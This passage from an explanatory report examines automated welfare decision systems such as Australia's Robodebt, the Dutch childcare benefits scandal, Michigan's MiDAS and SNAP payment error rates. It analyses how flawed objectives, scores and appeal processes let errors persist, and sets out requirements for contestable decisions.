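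That centre had 52 staff. To bring the average wait below one minute, it would need 125 according to Erlang-A and 194 according to the new model. The difference was much smaller at other centres. At the two where Erlang-A came closest to the actual waiting times, it underestimated the staff needed by less than 10 per cent. The state's data did not track redials, so Daw and colleagues had to infer them from court evidence and daily call patterns. Their exact staffing numbers are therefore uncertain, but the finding that callers returned to the queue is well supported.

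Missouri estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to get waits below two minutes. Daw and colleagues calculate that it could do this without hiring anyone if it made calls 75 per cent shorter or had people renew their benefits every year instead of every six months. Shortening calls that much seems unrealistic, and yearly renewals may require a change in federal policy.

Many people who miss interviews are eligible for benefits, although some economists argue that a tedious process can be useful because people who do not really need a benefit won't finish it. In a Los Angeles experiment, letting applicants call for an interview when it suited them increased approvals by 6 per cent. Missouri's system was similar on paper, but the flexibility could not help applicants if nobody answered their calls.

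### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

An agency may point to a low number of appeals as evidence that its decisions are accurate. Suppose the heating office makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. Only 5 per cent of the people with wrong decisions appeal, and 80 per cent of those 500 appeals succeed. The office corrects 400 decisions, and 9,600 remain wrong. If nobody appeals against a correct decision, the office can truthfully report that appeals overturned only 0.4 per cent of its decisions, although 10 per cent were wrong.

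The office could try to improve this in several ways:

| Change | Wrong decisions corrected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 9,600 |
| Every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds | 500 | 9,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 800 | 9,200 |
| The office applies one successful appeal to everyone with the same error | Up to 10,000 | As few as 0 |

Better hearings help only the people who get a hearing. The last option can help far more people if the wrong decisions share a cause, as they often do when software makes them.

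The real figures can be much lower than 5 per cent. Carney calculates that about 400 of Robodebt's 794,000 false debts, or roughly one in 2,000, reached the tribunal. The department had not marked which cases came from Robodebt, so finding the ones that reached the tribunal meant searching debt files by hand for suspiciously steady earnings. Nobody could do the same for internal reviews, so it is unknown how many people got their debts corrected or gave up at that stage. In Michigan too, the agency later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

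The success rate of appeals is not a good measure of accuracy, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

### How Robodebt survived its defeats

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard the Robodebt cases, had two levels. Hearings and reasons were private at the first level but would have been public at the second. If the department had appealed one of its roughly 210 first-level defeats and lost again, everyone with a similar debt could have learned of the ruling and cited it.

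The department never appealed. It could accept each defeat, correct that person's debt and keep using averages for everyone else. Lawyers call this administrative non-acquiescence. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, concludes that the department did this deliberately to avoid a ruling it would have had to apply to the whole scheme.

An agency can have good reasons to accept a loss without changing its policy, such as unusual facts in the case or a mistake by one tribunal member. Australian officials had long complained that tribunal rulings were inconsistent, and often treated each ruling as relevant only to its own case. That is reasonable after a few defeats, but much harder to defend after about 210 rulings against the same method.

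The Royal Commission's recommendations suggest that little of this information reached the people who could have acted on it. The Commission wanted both departments to have a system for identifying important tribunal rulings and alerting senior officials to them. It also recommended that the new tribunal publish first-level rulings that involved significant legal conclusions or affected social security policy.

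Other watchdogs did not make up for the tribunal's weakness. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had strong investigative powers but did not fully use them, and left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. Carney attributes this to a culture of "keeping in with government".

Robodebt ended only when the Federal Court stopped it, after more than three years. In 1977, a challenge over unemployment payments for school leavers reached a High Court ruling within months, even though Australia did not yet have most of its modern system for reviewing government decisions.

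### Why Dutch parents lost their appeals

In the Netherlands, appeals failed mainly because the highest court for benefits cases, part of the Council of State, agreed with the tax authority and for years accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

Even if Lotte, who was missing proof of €100, had understood the decision, kept every other receipt and found a good lawyer, a court applying its usual reading of the law would still have upheld the demand for €14,400. Easier access to appeals would have sent more parents to a court that was going to rule against them. A low success rate for appeals would have shown only that the tax authority and the court read the law in the same way.

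The rulings also made it harder to change the policy. After one of them, the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, gave up trying to soften it.

In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and ruled that the tax authority could take parents' circumstances into account. Because parliament had not changed the law, some legal scholars argue that officials and judges could have treated parents proportionately all along. Others put more blame on parliament, which had passed a strict law without a hardship clause.

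Australia's tribunal could correct a debt for one person but had no effective way to stop the scheme. The Dutch court had the power to change the rule for every parent, but left it in place for most of the decade that the tax authority used it.

### What ended the systems

Something other than ordinary appeals usually ended these systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 public disputes over AI and other algorithms, including the Arkansas, Idaho and Dutch cases but not Robodebt or Michigan's system. It found that people were more likely to succeed when they could show clear harm, trace it to an identifiable institution, form a coalition and go to a body that could enforce its decisions. It also helped if the institution had a workable alternative.

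The quickest successes had several of these advantages. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, which British students need for university. After protests and legal threats, the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. The harm was obvious, and a replacement was available. People who lose benefits, by contrast, usually find out separately, by letter, and may not know that thousands of others have the same problem.

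Arkansas argued in its defence that people whose care it had cut had to finish their administrative appeals before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. The state also made adjustments for individual plaintiffs while resisting a wider audit. It replaced the formula only after several lawsuits, and in a 2023 settlement agreed to pay damages and give people detailed explanations of future cuts.

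Idaho shows that even a court victory may not stop the harm. When the state refused to reveal how its formula worked, the plaintiffs argued that this denied them a fair chance to challenge cuts to their budgets. They won, and the state agreed to replace the formula. The state took so long that in March 2025 a court found it in contempt and appointed an outside official to supervise the work. The replacement was still incomplete in 2026, about 14 years after the lawsuit began. Pi and colleagues recommend treating enforcement as a separate stage that needs its own planning and pressure.

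The Dutch case ended through pressure from MPs, an inquiry and the government's resignation. Pi and colleagues focus on the discriminatory algorithm, but the all-or-nothing rule caused more of the harm, and the 2019 court ruling ended it.

In one of the more encouraging cases, errors were found without any appeals. Missouri published its new formula for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care before using it. Legal aid groups and an audit found systematic errors, and the state delayed the change. Some people still lost benefits when the state switched to the new formula in 2024, but fewer than first projected.

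The collection cannot show how often such challenges succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented public disputes. People who gave up before finding a lawyer or a journalist are mostly missing from it.

### Would Australia's reforms stop another Robodebt?

Australia has since changed its system more than most of these governments have. Carney tests the reforms by imagining a new scheme that has all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. This is a demanding test because Robodebt ended only when lawyers found a legal flaw, and a lawful scheme could still make many factual or mathematical mistakes.

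People would first have to discover how the scheme worked. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law may require agencies to disclose that they use software to make important decisions, but not how the software works. Cabinet documents are automatically exempt from freedom of information requests, so if the crucial details were in those documents, people could not obtain them this way. The Royal Commission recommended ending the exemption, but the government refused.

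Someone who did find a mistake would now have a better chance than Tom had. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It can publish first-level rulings and send important cases to a special panel, whose decisions other members must consider. Carney thinks these changes prevent the department from hiding its defeats as it did before. But the government has done nothing to make it easier to reach the tribunal, and has not yet widened the definition of a "decision".

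The new openness also depends on what the tribunal chooses to publish. It had finished 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 rulings in such cases by the end of July. Second-level hearings in these cases are no longer public.

The tribunal's president can now refer a widespread problem to ministers, department heads and the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body the government revived in 2024, so that one person's win can help others. Departments then have three months to tell the council what they have done. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned software that had assigned people's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. Carney praises the tribunal for spotting this quickly, but the council decided not to investigate. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful software that kept cancelling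 people's income support after the law had changed.

A government may not fix a problem even after a tribunal exposes it. Australian officials suspended debt recovery fairly quickly after the 2024 ruling on misassigned earnings. The UK government refused to redesign Universal Credit after similar findings, partly because it considered the work too expensive.

Carney concludes that Australia has restored a way to correct individual mistakes but has not ensured that it will correct the same mistake for everyone else. He wants a regulator that looks for harm without waiting for complaints, partly because a scheme can do harm quickly. Robodebt produced about 20,000 debts a week, so a similar scheme could create another 260,000 during the three months a department has to reply to the council.

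## What should the objective have been?

A better objective might not have prevented Robodebt. Ministers wanted savings, officials designed a scheme to produce them, and the software worked as designed, so several scholars blame politics rather than specification. Paul Henman's 2025 article on the scheme is subtitled "Why Robodebt Was Not a Techno-Failure". Carney places the article among research that blames a public service too eager to please ministers.

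*Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) similarly attributes Robodebt's harm to its design. Research on policy failures mostly describes poor implementation, such as overspending and delays, but Robodebt's computers did not fail, and the calculation was simple arithmetic that divided a yearly income by 26. The government had been matching benefit and tax records since 1991 without causing comparable harm. Under Robodebt, it deliberately weakened the human checks and made people disprove their debts.

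### Bad wording or bad intentions?

The objective the government stated in 2017 was hard to fault: people should be paid neither too much nor too little, but "exactly what they are entitled to". However, Whiteford found no evidence that overpayments had been growing, and concluded that the real purpose was to repair the budget. Priergaard explains in *Not my debt* that the idea suited the department because every year it had to cut spending and find savings to offset anything new. Extending its compliance checks was one of the only ways to do so, and officials had been extending them for about 30 years.

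An objective is badly written if the people who set it would change it once they saw the results. It is unlawful if they want something the law forbids. It is indifferent to harm if it gives no weight to damage they know about or could easily discover. The best evidence of which fault applies is usually what officials did after they learned of the damage.

| Case | What officials learned | What they did next | Likely fault |
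|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | The pilot increased investigations and barely improved results | Shelved the model within months | Badly written |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Staff warned that it found fraud too often | Turned off automatic findings, then defended them to a federal official | Unclear |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | Parents faced repayments close to a year's salary | Kept the rule for seven more years | Indifferent to harm |
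| Robodebt | A third of debts fell to zero on review | Kept averaging for more than two years | Unlawful and indifferent to harm |

The Robodebt entry is based on documents from the class action. According to Whiteford, they show that the minister for human services received a briefing with this figure as early as 1 March 2017.

It can be hard to establish what an organisation knew. For example, an official who never asks how many debts are wrong can truthfully say that nobody reported a problem. Van Krieken (2024), in *The Organization of Ignorance*, describes a "systemic, wilful ignorance" in the relationship between law, bureaucracy and politics, and sees it partly as a normal feature of organisations. *Ignoring harm, saving face* (2025) finds that senior officials cast doubt on legal and policy advice, sidelined people who raised concerns, and went to great lengths to avoid recording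 what they knew.

Graycar and Masters argue in *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021) that the scheme was meant to harm and stigmatise people on benefits, directly or as a side effect. The evidence for indifference is much stronger than for an intention to harm.

So the objection is largely right about Robodebt, at least from early 2017. No wording would have stopped a government willing to ignore it. But a written requirement could have made the scheme harder to start. The proposal that went to Cabinet falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change. If the rules had required a statement of what evidence would prove each debt, officials would have had to disclose the averaging or tell a more specific lie. An auditor or court could also have tested the scheme against that statement.

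Priergaard warns that better legal processes and oversight will not be enough while the budget rules stay the same. A department that must find new savings every year will keep looking for them among its claimants. The savings target is therefore part of the objective, even if it appears only in a budget document.

### Why recovered money is the wrong score

Suppose the heating office gets credit for every bill it sends unless the claimant successfully challenges it. If the bill is for an amount *D* and the chance of a successful challenge is *c*, then:

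*expected credit = D × (1 − c)*

Whether the person owes the money affects the formula's result only if it changes *c*, the chance that the person appeals multiplied by the chance that the appeal succeeds.

The office is considering billing three people 1,000 each. Olga owes the money. Felix owes nothing, and has his payslips and a sister who is a lawyer. Mara owes nothing either, but she has thrown her payslips away.

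| | Owes the money? | Chance of appealing | Chance of winning an appeal | Chance of a successful challenge | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | Yes | 20% | 5% | 1% | 990 |
| Felix | No | 60% | 90% | 54% | 460 |
| Mara | No | 5% | 60% | 3% | 970 |

Mara's false debt is worth almost as much to the office as Olga's real one, and more than twice as much as Felix's. The office can end up targeting people like Mara without anyone deciding to. If managers drop the kinds of cases they often lose on appeal, they will be left with people who owe money and people who do not appeal.

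The score also discourages the office from finding out the truth. Suppose the office can get anyone's payslips from their employer for 50. Mara's would clear her, so the office would spend 50 and lose an expected credit of 970. Olga's would make her debt impossible to challenge, but that would add at most 10. Checking therefore never raises the score. Making appeals harder does raise it, because if Felix's chance of a successful challenge fell from 54 to 20 per cent, his false debt would be worth 800 instead of 460.

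Recovered money would be an accurate score only if everyone with a false debt challenged it and won. About one in 2,000 of Robodebt's false debts reached the tribunal. The legal scholar O'Donovan, whom Whiteford quotes, objected in 2019 that debts had come to depend on a person's "capacity to contest" them.

Deanna Amato's case shows why it matters what an office counts. The department demanded about A$3,200 from her, plus a penalty, and took her tax refund of about A$1,700. After she went to court, the department obtained information from her employers, reduced the debt to A$1.48, and then dropped it. A freedom of information request revealed that the department had underpaid her by A$480.

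| What the office counts | Result for Amato |
|---|---|
| Debts raised | About A$3,200 gained |
| Money recovered | About A$1,700 gained |
| Debts supported by employers' evidence | A$1.48 gained |
| Overpayments and underpayments | A$480 owed to her |

### What the SNAP error rate rewards

The payment error rate for SNAP, the American food assistance programme, is a much better score than recovered money. It counts underpayments as well as overpayments. The US Department of Agriculture estimates it from random samples of cases. State auditors re-examine each sampled case, interview the household again and work out the correct benefit. A difference between the correct benefit and the amount paid counts as an error only if it exceeds a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

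The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments rather than subtracting them. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. These errors total $600,000, so the state's error rate is 6 per cent.

The federal government has always paid the full cost of benefits. Under the 2025 law, a state will pay 5 per cent of the cost if its error rate is at least 6 per cent but below 8, 10 per cent if the rate is at least 8 but below 10, and 15 per cent if it is 10 or higher. Blake cites an estimate that 35 states could have to pay, based on their 2025 rates. Grocery Dive reports that states may use either their 2025 or their 2026 rate for the first year.

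These steps make small differences very expensive. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits and whose error rate rises from 5.9 to 6 per cent makes $2 million more in errors but owes $100 million. Since the rate comes from a sample, a state could cross the line by luck. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that chance alone will make states' costs vary considerably from year to year. The law also lets states with extremely high rates start paying later, so a state near the cutoff could save money by making more errors. APHSA (2026), which represents state human services agencies, counts seven states above that cutoff of 13.33 per cent.

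The larger problem is that wrongful refusals and terminations are counted separately, in the case and procedural error rate (FRAC, 2026). The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) says this rate covers both wrong decisions and breaches of federal procedure, so it does not show how much food assistance families lost. A third measure, of how quickly states process applications, counts only approved applications. The cost-sharing rule uses only the payment error rate, so wrongful refusals do not directly raise a state's bill.

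*State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) analyses what this rewards. Suppose a very small state has issued $10,000 in benefits and made $1,000 in errors, an error rate of 10 per cent. Another household, entitled to $200, then applies.

| What the state does | Counted errors | Benefits issued | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $200, the correct amount | $1,000 | $10,200 | 9.80% |
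| Overpays by $50, within the tolerance | $1,000 | $10,250 | 9.76% |
| Overpays by $100 | $1,100 | $10,300 | 10.68% |
| Underpays by $100 | $1,100 | $10,100 | 10.89% |
| Wrongly refuses the household | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10.00% |

The state scores best by overpaying the household by $50, which increases the total without counting as an error. Refusing the household is worse than paying it correctly, but better than getting the amount wrong by $100. Corinth's general rule is that a state gains from enrolling a household only if the expected error, as a share of the household's benefit, is below the state's current error rate. If the state expects to get 15 per cent of a household's benefit wrong, it does better to refuse. People with irregular earnings are probably the hardest to pay accurately, so the score gives states the most reason to turn them away.

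If the state had to count the $200 it wrongly withheld as an error, refusing the household would give an error rate of 12 per cent, the worst result in the table. States would need to estimate what refused households should have received. This is difficult when an application is incomplete, but states already review samples of refusals.

It is unclear how far states have acted on this incentive. Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2026), a progressive think tank, reports that some have tried to reduce errors partly by making SNAP harder for eligible families to get. Its later article, *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026), notes that participation has fallen far more than officially forecast, including among groups the law's new eligibility limits did not target. But the law also tightened work requirements, and Corinth found no link between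 the strength of a state's incentive to reduce errors and the fall in its caseload. That result weakens the case against cost sharing but does not settle it, because states might all have responded the same way.

A state can also change its payment error rate without changing how accurately it pays people. If a family's income changes after approval, the difference counts as an error only if the family had to report the change. Code for America's *Common Missteps on the Road to Lower SNAP Payment Error Rates* (2026) points out that states can choose whether to require reports of most small changes, so a state that asks for fewer reports will record fewer errors. Foundation for Government Accountability's *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* (2025), which supports stricter checks, accuses state agencies of falsifying their data to hide errors. Some states have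 even considered leaving SNAP, according to Chohlas-Wood. Leaving would eliminate a state's payment errors because it would no longer pay SNAP benefits.

There is still a good argument for making states pay something. A state that overpays is spending federal money, so it has had less reason to be careful. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Turman (2026) argues that Congress should keep to the schedule so that states with high error rates cannot keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. States have responded by training staff and checking more cases before payment, some with the help of AI.

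Under current law, cost sharing begins in October 2027 for most of the affected states. On 6 December 2026, the leaders of the congressional agriculture committees released a farm bill that would delay it until the 2030 fiscal year (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the bill, and the conservative House Freedom Caucus opposed the delay (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). A delay would give states time to improve, but it would not by itself make the score count wrongful refusals.

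### What lax checking costs

An agency that tries only to avoid false accusations can lose large sums to fraud. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Congress created emergency unemployment benefits for people such as the self-employed, and at first let applicants certify their own eligibility. States were under pressure to pay quickly, and criminals claimed in other people's names. The losses were far greater than the value of Robodebt's false debts. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11 to 15 per cent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

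Robodebt's methods would not have prevented this identity fraud, because averaging someone's past income does not reveal whether another person has stolen their identity. Checking identities before payment could have stopped much of it, with little inconvenience to most honest applicants. Some people would have struggled to pass the check, and any delay would have hurt people who had just lost their jobs. Even so, identity checks were an alternative to both trusting everyone and accusing thousands of innocent people.

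The Dutch government may have repeated its original mistake in reverse when it compensated parents. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who received compensation were not victims. Each of those 20,000 got €30,000 or more, so the total paid to them would be at least €600 million.

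The government had decided to treat parents as victims if the tax authority had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Officials warned from the start that many of the parents being treated as victims had received a letter. Records of the letters existed, but ministers blocked their use. NRC's sources said that politicians and senior officials feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again. The finance ministry replied that it had assumed the records were incomplete and had chosen to believe parents. It also said that nobody could know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

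Believing parents was reasonable if the government's records were unreliable, but it was much less reasonable to avoid checking the records. Checking a random sample of a few hundred files could have shown early on whether they were reliable, without making 44,000 families prove their case.

### Entitlement as a limit

No target can cover everything an office should do. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Indiana's contract with IBM, for example, rewarded fast refusals as much as fast approvals. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for work that is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. So it can be better to reward speed only weakly, or not at all.

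*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares an AI system's objective to an incomplete contract. People fill the gaps in a contract with shared norms, and courts can supply terms that nobody wrote down. A machine that follows only its written reward cannot do this. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer could ask Tom's employer when he had earned his wages. When the department removed the officer, it also removed unwritten judgment that its targets had relied on.

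The most important of these unwritten terms is that an office may not save money by taking something a person is entitled to. An objective should state this as a limit, because if false debts only lower the office's score, large enough savings can outweigh any number of them. The limit would forbid the office to demand more than the evidence shows a person owes, or to refuse a benefit without evidence that the person fails to meet a condition for it. The office would still make mistakes when the evidence was wrong, but it could not treat missing evidence as proof that a person owes money or is ineligible.

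Under this limit, Robodebt's software could not have sent Tom a bill. The department would have had to find out what he earned each fortnight or close the case.

The Dutch case shows why "follow the law" is too imprecise a limit. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. A rule against reclaiming more than the actual overpayment would have reduced Lotte's debt from €14,400 to €96, however the court read the law.

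In South Africa, the limit would have exposed a conflict that better software could not solve. The budget was far too small to pay R370 a month to everyone whose income was low enough to qualify. Dividing the 2024/25 budget equally among them would have given each person about R153 a month. Parliament could have chosen a smaller grant, a larger budget or a narrower legal test. Any of these would have been more honest than promising R370 and relying on faulty checks to keep people out.

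### Counting errors and savings

An objective should count mistakes against claimants, including benefits they never received, as well as mistakes in their favour. Idaho never counted the people its formula gave too little. A count would have shown how many people faced serious shortages, though not how to repair the formula.

Even a correct debt can leave someone worse off than they should be. Whiteford discusses an example from the Australian government's own evidence, in which a man mistakenly reported his after-tax income and owed A$3,000. Because the benefit was taxable, he had also paid A$570 too much tax on it. The time limit for correcting a tax assessment was two years, but Robodebt could go back seven, so he might have had to repay the full debt without getting the tax back.

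An office should get credit only for savings that somebody else has verified. The Dutch benefits department in effect assessed its own savings, because it decided which awards counted as incorrect. Independent checking could have made a large difference in Michigan, where the agency later reversed about 70 per cent of its unappealed fraud findings. A score that credited only confirmed findings would have been less than a third as high.

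Checking a random sample of cases is enough to estimate how often a system is wrong. If an auditor had checked a random 400 of the notices Robodebt sent in a week and found a third to be wrong, the true share for that week would very probably have been within five percentage points of that. The auditor would have needed evidence from employers, because a lack of complaints would not prove that the notices were correct.

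Work that an office shifts onto claimants should not count as a saving either. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, puts the scheme's savings goal at A$4.77 billion, including reductions in public service costs. Some of those reductions depended on making people find old payslips that the department used to request from employers.

### Assumptions, thresholds and stopping points

Before an office starts looking for fraud, it should write down how much it expects to find and then check that figure against a random sample. It also has to define what it counts as fraud. If Dutch officials had tested the 80 per cent assumption by looking for missing paperwork, they might well have confirmed it, because record-keeping was poor. A useful test would have measured how many parents had deliberately claimed money they were not entitled to.

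Whiteford points to another warning sign in the number of cases, which Robodebt raised from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Either most of the new cases were spurious or the old administration had been extraordinarily weak. If officials had written down how many real debts they expected, they would have had to explain the difference.

The certainty an office needs before it acts should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, as the earlier calculation showed. The UK's Universal Credit advances model can reasonably use a fairly weak signal to send a request to an employee, as long as most honest applicants wait only an extra day. The same signal would not justify suspending someone's income for months. In February 2014 the Dutch managers made it easier to stop a benefit, even though parents still risked having to repay all of it.

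An action based on a prediction still needs to be justified, however accurate the prediction is. Angelina Wang and colleagues make this argument in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), a critique of systems that make decisions about people by using machine learning to predict their futures. They warn that the predicted outcome often differs from what decision makers care about, and that predicting a problem does not show which response would help. Amsterdam's model predicted which applications staff would label "investigation worthy". Even perfect predictions would have reproduced the staff's mistakes, and would not have shown whether an investigation was better than a phone call.

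Finally, every programme needs a named official who is responsible for its results and has the power to stop it. In Arkansas, even the official in charge of the care programme did not understand the formula. In Australia, one department was responsible for benefits policy and another ran the scheme. Priergaard considers this split one of the causes of Robodebt.

The official should also have to stop the programme under conditions set in advance, because by the time problems appear, people may have budgets and careers to protect. Suppose Robodebt's approval had required a halt if reviews reduced more than 10 per cent of debts to zero. The 33 per cent figure in the March 2017 briefing would have triggered the halt more than two and a half years before the Federal Court's order. A minister could still have overruled the condition, but would have had to do so openly. An independent auditor should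 check whether the condition has been met, since officials who would lose savings by stopping have a reason not to check.

Stopping new decisions is not enough if the agency keeps collecting on the old ones. Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but Kristen Mendyk kept losing money to the agency until July 2016.

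## What makes an automated decision contestable?

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could no longer stop welfare payments first and hold a hearing later, because someone who loses the payments by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. The city also had to explain in advance why it planned to stop the payments. At the hearing, recipients could present evidence, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. Someone who had not made the original decision then had to decide the case on that evidence and give reasons.

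Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

The majority reasoned that eligibility for disability benefits did not depend on financial need and that doctors' reports were usually reliable. George Eldridge could respond in writing, and would receive the missed payments if he later won. But a decision after a hearing took more than a year. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped.

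### The Mathews factors and a cut in care

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours of care when Arkansas began using a formula to set them. Her loss was closer to the one in *Goldberg*, because back pay cannot replace a meal or a bath she missed months ago. The risk of error was also high. The software had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, although it is unclear whether this affected Dobbs. The nurse who assessed her could not change the result.

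The state's interest was mainly money. Suppose care costs $20 an hour and an appeal takes ten weeks. Keeping Dobbs's hours during the appeal would cost 24 × 20 × 10 = $4,800, which the state might never get back if the cut was right. Let *e* be the chance that the cut was wrong and *H* the harm that ten weeks of a wrongful cut would do, expressed in money. The state should keep paying if:

*e × H > (1 − e) × 4,800*

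The answer depends heavily on *e*. In *Mathews*, the parties offered reversal rates that ranged from 3.3 per cent of all decisions to 58.6 per cent of appealed decisions. To justify keeping the hours, the harm would have to exceed about $141,000 at the lower rate but only about $3,400 at the higher one. Neither reversal rate is a reliable error rate, and a state that has never checked a random sample of its decisions has little basis for choosing a figure between them.

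Software also makes a safeguard more valuable, because one check can find a mistake that affects many people. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to check the formula. That is a lot to spend on one person's appeal, but it comes to $100 per person if the check finds a mistake that affects 300 people. The legal scholar Danielle Citron made a similar argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits software, in effect making policy without the public notice that a new rule requires. Citron's proposals included recording the facts and rules behind every decision and requiring hearing officers to explain any reliance on the computer's answer.

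### Six requirements

The earlier failures suggest six requirements for a decision that people can contest.

| Requirement | A failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Notice that reaches the person | Michigan kept sending fraud questionnaires to addresses from which the post office had returned its letters |
| Reasons and evidence specific to the case | Dutch parents could often see that officials had checked them, but not why |
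| The agency carries the burden of proof | Robodebt made people find payslips that were up to five years old |
| No recovery during a dispute | Michigan took Grant Bauserman's tax refund after he had protested on time |
| A reviewer who can change the result | Nurses in Arkansas could not correct hours they thought were wrong |
| Correction for everyone affected by the same fault | Australia kept using averages after about 210 tribunal defeats |

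Notice has to show the person what to dispute. If Robodebt had sent Tom a letter listing his income for each fortnight, he could have quickly spotted the A$500 listed for fortnights when he had earned nothing. General information about the software also helps. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain on their websites how their automated decisions work, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert could have used those rules to find the income averaging, but Tom would still have needed the figures from his own file.

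The burden of proof matters more as a debt gets older. In 2016, Australia abolished its six-year limit on suing to recover benefit debts. The Commission wanted the limit restored because it saw no reason to treat people on benefits differently from other debtors. It also wanted people to have ample opportunity to challenge a debt before the agency refers it for recovery. If recovery pauses during a dispute, some people who owe money will dispute the debt just to delay paying, but an agency can limit the delay by deciding disputes quickly.

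The Commission's proposals were weakest on correcting every case affected by an error. It wanted tribunal rulings tracked and published, and the benefits agency's lawyers trained to give them due regard. Senior officials could then no longer claim not to know of a problem, but the proposals would not oblige them to reopen anyone else's case. A stronger rule would make the agency find every decision that relied on the same faulty step, stop collecting the resulting debts and recalculate the decisions. It would also need someone to look for faults that no tribunal has found, such as the body the Commission suggested to monitor and audit automated decisions. Australia's benefits agency unlawfully assigned earnings to the wrong fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*.

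### Explanation or evidence?

The explanation Tom gets is that his income was too high for the benefit he received. To contest the debt, he needs to check whether that is true. Stewart examined how much it matters whether people can check an explanation or only receive one, using 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. The cases covered 19 countries and seven areas, including government benefits, jobs and housing.

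Stewart recorded whether the people challenging each system got full, partial or no access to evidence about it. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. Of the 168 cases, 48 were still running.

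| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Full access seems to do worse than partial access only because the sample includes six cases against online platforms, which American law shields from liability for what their users post. People cannot win a case with evidence if the law does not recognise their claim. The Dutch parents had the same problem while the highest court accepted the all-or-nothing rule.

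The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access to evidence, about 94 per cent succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

These figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and a strong case may both persuade a judge to order disclosure and go on to win. One person did all the coding, which could also exaggerate the link because Stewart counted access as partial if people could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people with strong cases are more likely to do that. The "no access" group has only 11 or 13 finished cases, depending on which of the study's tables is used. With one success in 11, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 40 per cent. The sample also includes Amazon's internal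 audit of its own hiring software, which was not a legal challenge.

A person who cannot check a decision can only guess whether it is wrong, so the argument for access does not depend on these numbers. Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. Within 30 days of a decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the version of the software that decided it and see what changes. In Michigan, Ray could have changed his questionnaire answer from "needed the money" to "Other" and seen the finding of fraud disappear. Someone in Arkansas could have removed cerebral palsy from their record, seen that their hours stayed the same, and asked why.

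The Michigan example also shows the main objection to testing: people could learn which answers avoid suspicion. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems. That restriction is sensible for a risk score that criminals might try to evade, but the same concern is a poor reason to hide how an agency calculates a debt, because knowing the correct formula does not help anyone change what their employer reported. Testing also takes time and skill, so many people would need free help.

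### Do people notice when they cannot contest a decision?

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) tested how people in the UK react to descriptions of government AI. The 1,198 participants each read three scenarios, about tax, welfare and bail, in which either people or AI did the work. The AI versions either listed only the benefits or added a paragraph about one risk, such as decisions that are hard to challenge.

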